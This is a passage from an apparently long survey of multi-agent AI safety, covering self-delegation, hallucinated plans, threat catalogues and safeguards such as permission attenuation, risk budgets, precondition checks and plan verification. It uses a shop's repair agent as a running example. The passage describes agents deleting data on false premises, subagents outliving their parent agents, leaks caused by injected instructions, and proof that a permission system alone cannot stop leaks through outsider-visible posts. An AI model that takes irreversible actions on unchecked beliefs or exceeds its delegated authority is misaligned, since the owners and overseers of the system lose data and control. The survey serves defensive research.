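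Reid and colleagues deliberately leave out failures that need only one agent, which they treat as background. Their framework therefore covers a hallucinated plan only when other agents rely on it, as they did with the AI Village's imaginary mailing list. A company using the framework would need another method to find out how often its agents invent backups. Reid and colleagues also did not try to list every failure, so a risk's absence doesn't mean they consider it unimportant.

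In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the narrower question of how to adapt existing identity and authorisation systems to AI agents. This matters for self-delegation because a company that gives each instance its own identity can record which one received permission to delete tables and withdraw that permission when the task ends. Identity and authorisation systems would help much less with hallucinated plans, because the shop's repair subagent could prove its identity and hold a valid permission even though the backup folder was empty.

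### What the catalogues cover

The table compares the documents on six points. Even a brief mention counts, and a dash means that neither yes nor no has been established.

| Document | Self-delegation named | Hallucinated plan named | Failure without an attacker | Spread between instances | Likelihood estimated | Control proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zambare and colleagues | Yes, undefined | Yes, undefined | Barely, as telemetry drift | Yes, through attacks | Low, medium or high, by judgement | Yes |
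| OWASP's guide | Partly, as agents that start processes and delegate tasks | Partly, as cascading hallucination | Yes, mainly in the introduction | Yes | None in its list of threats | Yes |
| OWASP's *Top 10* | Partly, as agents that delegate on their own | Yes, as a hallucinating planner | Yes, the Replit case | Yes | – | Yes |
| OWASP's AIVSS | Partly, as an orchestrator that passes on permissions | Partly, as hallucinated output | Yes | Yes | Uses the existence of an exploit instead | Yes |
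| Microsoft's taxonomy | – | – | Its scope includes safety failures | – | – | Yes |
| Reid and colleagues | Yes, as subagents that outlive their parent | By example, the mailing list | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |

Most of the documents in the table mention some form of each behaviour, and all of them propose controls, so the table doesn't support the claim that security experts have ignored these behaviours. The documents cover the spread of false information between agents particularly well, although this was the harder part of the problem to test with a single model.

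The estimates of likelihood are much weaker. The ratings by Zambare and colleagues and the exploit term in AIVSS both rest on judgement rather than measured failure rates. For some hallucinated plans, an analyst could start from the rates that researchers measured with impossible tasks, but would have to guess for self-delegation because there is little data on how often subagents receive too much authority.

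### Are general categories enough?

Arguably, the catalogues don't need separate entries for self-delegation and hallucinated plans. OWASP's older list of risks for language model applications already includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. The category applies whatever causes the model to go wrong, including a hallucination. On this view, if the shop's agent couldn't delete tables, it wouldn't matter whether the false belief came from an attacker, a subagent or the model itself. A short list of broad categories is also easier to use than one with an entry for every possible mistake.

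This is a strong argument about authority. An analyst checking the shop for excessive agency would probably notice that an agent can delete the orders table without asking anyone. Removing that permission would prevent the loss, even if the analyst hadn't predicted that the backup would be missing.

The argument is weaker when the agent needs the dangerous permission to do its job. Repairing a database sometimes means deleting a damaged table. The usual compromise is to require a person's approval, so the harness would wake the engineer and ask whether the agent may delete the table and restore it from last night's backup. The engineer also believes the backup exists and would probably say yes. Because there is no backup, the shop would then lose its orders despite an appropriate permission, a human check and a complete log.

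OWASP's advice on T5 is more useful here. OWASP recommends a second validation of anything an AI system generates before the system uses it in a critical decision. This would save the orders table if the validator opened the backup folder, but it might fail if the validator were another copy of the model that only reread the plan.

The broad categories deal less well with self-delegation. Suppose the company follows OWASP's advice on T3 and stops agents from delegating privileges outside predefined workflows. The repair subagent could no longer delete the table, but it could still falsely report that a backup exists and recommend the deletion. The main agent, which has permission, could then delete the table. The rule wouldn't prevent this, because one instance gives the other a false claim rather than a privilege.

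An experienced analyst might work this out from the existing categories, especially cascading failures. A less experienced one would probably find the dangerous permission but miss the false premise. An analyst using the excessive agency category examines what an agent can do, but the shop's failure also depends on what the agent believes and who told it.

Any of these catalogues would be more likely to reveal the problem if analysts added two lists. For each irreversible action, they would list which facts must be true and how the system checks them at their source. For each agent that can start others, they would list how many it may start, what authority those agents receive, what they report back and what stops them. At the shop, completing the first list would mean asking someone to open the backup folder.

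## Safeguards that have been proved or tested

Developers can build both of these lists into the harness, so that it limits what subagents may do and checks the facts behind a dangerous action. The evidence for such safeguards is uneven. Some have a mathematical proof, which holds only when its assumptions are true. Researchers have tested others on prototypes, often with small models or narrow sets of tasks, and a few are still only recommendations.

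### Permissions that can only narrow

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a program that enforces attenuation from outside the model. The model can propose any action, but the program decides whether it runs. A trusted component turns the user's request into an initial grant, and each subagent's grant comes from its parent's. In the shop, two of the grants might look like this:

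| Part of the grant | Main agent | Subagent that reads logs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Repair | Repair/logs |
| Kinds of data | Logs, code, orders | Logs |
| Operations | Read, write, delete, send, delegate | Read, send |
| Destinations | Engineer, database, subagents | None except the main agent |
| Further levels of delegation | 1 | 0 |

A subagent's purpose must match its parent's or fall within it. Its data, operations and destinations must be subsets of its parent's, and it must have fewer levels of delegation left. The main agent's list of destinations would therefore also include the main agent itself, so that subagents could report to it. If the main agent tried to let a subagent send data to an outside address that the main agent's own grant doesn't include, the program would refuse before the subagent started.

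Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant that descends from it, so a subagent that outlives its parent loses its permissions too.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard against attackers who plant instructions in documents, memory or messages. In a basic test, it blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. The researchers treat this only as a check that the program follows its own rules, because every attack either attempted something outside the grant or used a cancelled grant.

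A longer test used conversations between agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Private data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in nine with it. The agents using DelegateGuard also completed all 45 runs that had no attack. The model itself was no safer, since it kept proposing harmful actions and once repeated a request that the program had just refused.

A simple list of approved destinations stops many of the same leaks. In ten further cases, a subagent either acted after its task had been cancelled or sent the wrong data to an approved destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list allowed them.

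The protection depends on the initial grant. When the grant included one unnecessary outside destination, 30 of the 45 basic attacks succeeded. Other mistakes in the grant, such as leaving out the permission to send, blocked all legitimate work. These tests concern self-delegation under attack and mostly measure leaks, so they are only indirect evidence about accidental deletions.

### A leak that permissions cannot stop

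All nine remaining leaks came from the code-review task, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no system of permissions alone can close this gap:

1. Suppose a subagent may post to a destination that outsiders can see.
2. The program decides by looking at who is acting, for what purpose, with what kind of data, by what operation, and where the data will go. It does not look at the content or the amount.
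3. It allows a harmless comment. A comment containing a secret can match the harmless one on every point that the program checks.
4. The program must therefore allow that comment too, and an outsider can read the secret.

Labels on the data do not prevent leaks if the subagent is authorised to handle data with that label. The remedy is to examine the content itself. In a separate set of 26 attacks, a monitor that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate actions. DelegateGuard let three attacks through and blocked no legitimate actions.

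### A shared budget for risk

Attenuation limits each subagent but not the total risk from many subagents that all hold dangerous permissions. Wang proposes a risk budget for the whole tree of subagents. Subagents first explore in a sandbox, where outside controls make the specified harm impossible. They can read, test and write drafts there without using the budget. A separate program deducts from the budget only when a subagent receives the power to do irreversible harm.

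Suppose the shop accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe per repair. Three subagents work on an isolated copy of the database, which uses none of this allowance. One then asks to change the live database. The program estimates a 0.4% chance of catastrophe and deducts it, leaving 0.6%. If the next request has an estimated risk of 0.7%, the program refuses it or asks for a narrower one. Each new attempt at the same action requires another deduction. A parent agent can transfer part of its remaining allowance to a subagent, but cannot duplicate it.

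Wang assumes that, given everything known before an action is approved, the chance that it causes a catastrophe is at most the charge for that action. The program keeps the sum of the charges at or below the budget δ, so the chance that any approved action causes a catastrophe is at most δ, however the tree grows.

The proof uses the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one event cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances:

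P(H₁ or H₂ or …) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + … ≤ E[a₁ + a₂ + …] ≤ δ

The middle step averages the assumption about each charge over all possible runs. The subagents need not fail independently. If their failures overlap, the sum counts some runs more than once, which only makes the bound more conservative.

The difficult part is estimating the charges. As in Wang's selection example, a charge of r can be right on average, but the true risk is 2r if the parent requests authority only for the difficult branches. With a budget of 5% and r at 1%, the program would approve five requests, each with a true risk of 2%. If they fail independently, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, nearly twice the budget. The theorem still holds, but its assumption fails here because the charge doesn't reflect how the parent chose the branches.

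A hallucinated plan can cause the same problem. If the program that estimates the risk also wrongly assumes that a backup was made last night, it may assign a risk of 0.4% to a deletion that will almost certainly lose the orders.

Wang tested the budget only in simulations without language models. In one, an agent picked the best of several candidates and used its authority once. When every candidate counted as 1% risk toward the budget as soon as it was created, a 5% budget allowed only five. When only the chosen candidate counted, the agent could compare 14, and the average result improved by 5.75%.

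### Adjusting how much to delegate

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) measures the degree of delegation with a number α, which runs from 0, where the subagent only makes a recommendation, to 1, where it acts without review. One part of the system learns how much weight to give safety in each situation. Another chooses a subagent and a value of α while keeping the chance of an unsafe decision below a set limit.

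Sun gives three theoretical results:

- **More weight on safety never makes the chosen policy less safe.** This is close to one of Sun's assumptions, which is that more weight on safety never increases the expected rate of unsafe decisions.
- **The method for finding the policy converges at a predictable rate.** The proof needs a smooth, bowl-shaped optimisation problem, which neural networks generally do not provide.
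- **Responsibility can be divided along a chain of subagents.** Sun's formula gives each of two subagents a share of 0.4 if their values of α are 0.8 and 0.5. Sun states that the shares add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.8. The calculation works if the main agent keeps the remaining 0.2.

The April 2026 paper contains no experimental results, only plans for tests in medicine, finance and education. It takes the definition of a safe decision as given. It leaves how the guarantees combine when subagents delegate again to later work. It also does not cover cases where a subagent carries out a safely delegated task unsafely.

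### Checking a step before it runs

The simplest safeguard against hallucinated plans is to check an action's preconditions just before it happens. Shan and colleagues built StateMirror to do this for coding agents. It works out which files, packages and functions a proposed command needs, then looks for them without changing anything. If one is missing, it blocks the command and tells the agent why. If it cannot determine whether one exists, it lets the command through.

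In a test on 2,508 actions that human annotators had labelled, StateMirror caught 72% of the hallucinated ones, and 94% of its warnings were correct. The best of three language models that judged the same actions caught 53%, and 69% of its warnings were correct. A typical check took StateMirror 1.5 milliseconds and that model almost 18 seconds.

The warnings helped agents correct their next action but not finish more tasks. In 79 runs where StateMirror found a hallucinated action, the agent solved 48 tasks whether or not StateMirror intervened. This is unsurprising, because most of these errors would have produced an error message anyway. Blocking the action reduced the running time by 15.8%.

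A narrower check rejects calls to tools that are not currently available. In *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026), such a check stopped a call on 2.3% of turns. The model then chose an available tool in 78% of those cases and asked the user for clarification in the rest.

An agent can act on a false premise without getting an error message. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested edits that refer to lines by number. After a simulated shift of one line, 99.1% of these edits changed the wrong lines without warning. Edits that quoted the text they were replacing and required one exact match never did so. The result matters for self-delegation because one subagent can insert a line while another is preparing an edit, although Althoubi did not test several agents together.

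StateMirror would probably not save the shop's orders. The restore command needs a backup file, so StateMirror could block it. But a backup is not a precondition of the delete command, because a database can delete a table without one. If the plan deletes the table first, the warning comes after the orders are gone.

### Checking the whole plan

Protecting the table requires a rule that connects two steps. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, express such rules in formal logic. One of their rules for an airline agent allows it to cancel a booking only after checking that the customer has not already flown. A similar rule for the shop would be:

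for every deletion d, there is an earlier backup test b such that table(b) = table(d) and result(b) = true

Soteria has the model write its plan as a set of steps and branches, then uses a theorem prover to check every path through it. If a path breaks a rule, the model receives an explanation and tries again. While the agent works, a monitor also checks each call, because the agent may depart from the plan or the prover may fail to verify all of it.

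He et al. tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail, and file and document work. Soteria broke none of the rules. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. On retail tasks, the figures were 90.4% and 46.5%.

The perfect record comes from the monitor, not the proof. In airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, checking plans in advance reduced violations from 13 to 10, and adding the monitor reduced them to zero. The researchers measured violations against the same rules that Soteria enforced, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results. Soteria also sometimes reduced the share of tasks completed. On file and document tasks, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without safeguards, including runs that broke rules, and 18.6% with Soteria.

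*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model instead of a theorem prover to check plans. On one set of tasks with GPT-5.4, checking the plan raised the share of runs without an invalid call from 47% to 94%. The final success rate was 94% either way, because agents with unchecked plans usually recovered from their mistakes. Recovering afterwards may be enough when an invalid call only returns an error, but it doesn't help when the call does something irreversible.

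Rezaeian and colleagues found no consistent benefit on airline and retail tasks, possibly because users' replies made the plans out of date. Soteria, by He and colleagues, had better results on similar tasks, perhaps because it writes a new plan after each message and monitors every call.

Like any validator, both approaches need an accurate description of the world. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had one for every puzzle in their tests, but acknowledge giving up realism to get it. He and colleagues needed a few hours per area of work to produce between 24 and 41 rules. Open-ended work has no complete list of rules, and a false rule can make things worse. If the shop's description included a rule that the nightly job always produces a backup, the prover would approve the plan to delete the table. Requiring a fresh test of the backup avoids this, but only if someone thinks to include that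 rule.

### Filtering actions by agreement

Hammar and colleagues avoid the need for a complete model of the world by using disagreement as a warning sign. Their system has a language model propose three actions for recovering from a cyberattack and predict how much longer the recovery would take after each. It then calculates a consistency score:

λ = exp[−(β/N) Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²]

N is the number of actions, Tᵢ is the predicted time after action i, T̄ is the average prediction, and β is 0.9. Predictions of 5, 5 and 5 steps give a score of 1, while 5, 5 and 6 give about 0.82. The system acts only if the score is above 0.9. Otherwise, it gets feedback, for example from a simulated copy of the network, and tries again.

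To set the threshold, the researchers collected 100 cases in which the system would have chosen a hallucinated action. For a 5% limit, their method uses the 96th-lowest score. If a new hallucinated case comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 101 cases. It passes only if it ranks in the top five, so its chance of passing is 5/101, or just under 5%.

This limits how many of the hallucinated actions pass the filter, but it doesn't limit how many of the passing actions are hallucinated. It also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. If all three predictions share a false belief, they can still get a perfect score, for example when every proposed repair relies on the same false assumption about a backup. If five of the 100 calibration cases had perfect scores, the threshold would be 1 and the system would never act.

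On 25 recorded incidents, the system needed an average of 12.0 actions to recover, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the larger models tested. The filter cut hallucinated actions from 6% to 2%, but it explains only part of the system's advantage over the larger models, because the researchers had trained their model for this kind of work. About half of the system's requests for feedback were unnecessary.

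### Handovers that keep the conditions

A check in the harness can block an action, but a subagent must also be given the conditions on its work. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests several ways a firm restriction can weaken as it passes between agents. A summary may turn a ban into a caution, or an agent may put a deadline ahead of the restriction or leave the next agent to obtain an approval. In the shop, "do not delete the table until someone has opened the backup" could become "check backups where possible".

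*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measures a similar loss in a system whose main agent delegates coding to subagents. In 29 of 292 finished programs (9.9%), the required input and output format was lost in the handover. Among programs for compliance review, those with this loss scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. An agent working alone read the format from the original file, so giving subagents that file might work better than asking the main agent to describe it.

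A structured handover uses a form with required entries, such as the user's restrictions, the facts the plan relies on, and how someone checked each fact. An instance can write "yes" beside "backup available" without checking, but if the form requires the backup's location, the time of its last test and the result, the next instance has details it can verify.

There is more evidence that the problem exists than that this remedy works. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports a loss from handovers in all six models tested. It also describes an experiment by KC and Budathoki, who interrupted coding agents and had others continue from the files alone, the full record, free-form notes or structured notes. That experiment covers one handover of a clearly specified task, which is simpler than a tree of subagents. The safety document helped Srinivasan and colleagues'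 teams, which is encouraging, but it set out requirements before the work began and was not a form for reporting facts.

### Checking the result against the request

Each subagent can complete its assignment while the engineer's request remains unmet. For example, one might restore an empty table and another might restart the shop, and both reports would be true. A final check should therefore compare the shop itself with the original request.

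*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a read-only check that runs after each action and returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is useful when a change takes time to appear. During a long restore, for instance, the agent waits if the check returns "unknown", but might start a second restore if it returns "false". In the shop example, the check could compare the number of orders with a count taken before the repair.

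Before a task ends, Soteria checks for unfinished obligations, such as reading a file back after writing it. But these obligations come from rules that people wrote in advance, which may not cover everything the user asked for. Soteria's tests also did not include agents that start their own subagents. For self-delegation, checking the whole result against the original request is still mainly a recommendation.

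*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that checks run after a task cannot prevent harm that has already happened. It adds that checking a plan in advance requires the complete plan, and that checking each action as it comes cannot cover actions the agent has not yet chosen.

### The safeguards in the shop

The table applies the safeguards to the plan to delete the orders table and restore it from the missing backup.

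| Safeguard | Support | Likely effect in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | Enforced by design, tested against attacks | Stops the log reader from deleting the table, but not a repair subagent with permission |
| Risk budget | Proved if the charges are valid, tested in simulations | Charges too little if the estimate assumes a backup |
| Safe Bilevel Delegation | Proved under strong assumptions, untested | Could send the decision to the engineer if someone has marked deletion as high-risk |
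| Check of a command's own preconditions | Tested on coding agents | Blocks the restore, perhaps after the deletion |
| Rule requiring a backup test before deletion | Similar rules tested in other settings | Blocks the deletion |
| Filtering by agreement | Proved for cases like the calibration set, tested on 25 incidents | Fails if every proposal assumes the backup exists |
| Structured handover | Mostly recommended | Shows that nobody tested the backup, if the form asks |
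| Final check | Partly tested | Finds the missing orders after the loss |

Attenuation limits the damage but does not reveal that the backup is missing. Checking the backup folder reveals this but does not limit how many subagents the agent starts. DelegateGuard's grants limit the depth of the subagent tree but not the number of subagents at each level, so the harness also needs to cap their number and computing use.

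The shop could combine these measures without describing its whole system in formal logic. The harness would give delete permission only to the repair subagent, cap the number of subagents, and require a successful backup test right before any deletion. If the test failed, the harness would block the deletion, and the repair subagent could rename the damaged table and build a new one beside it. The engineer would still have to recover the old orders from the renamed table.
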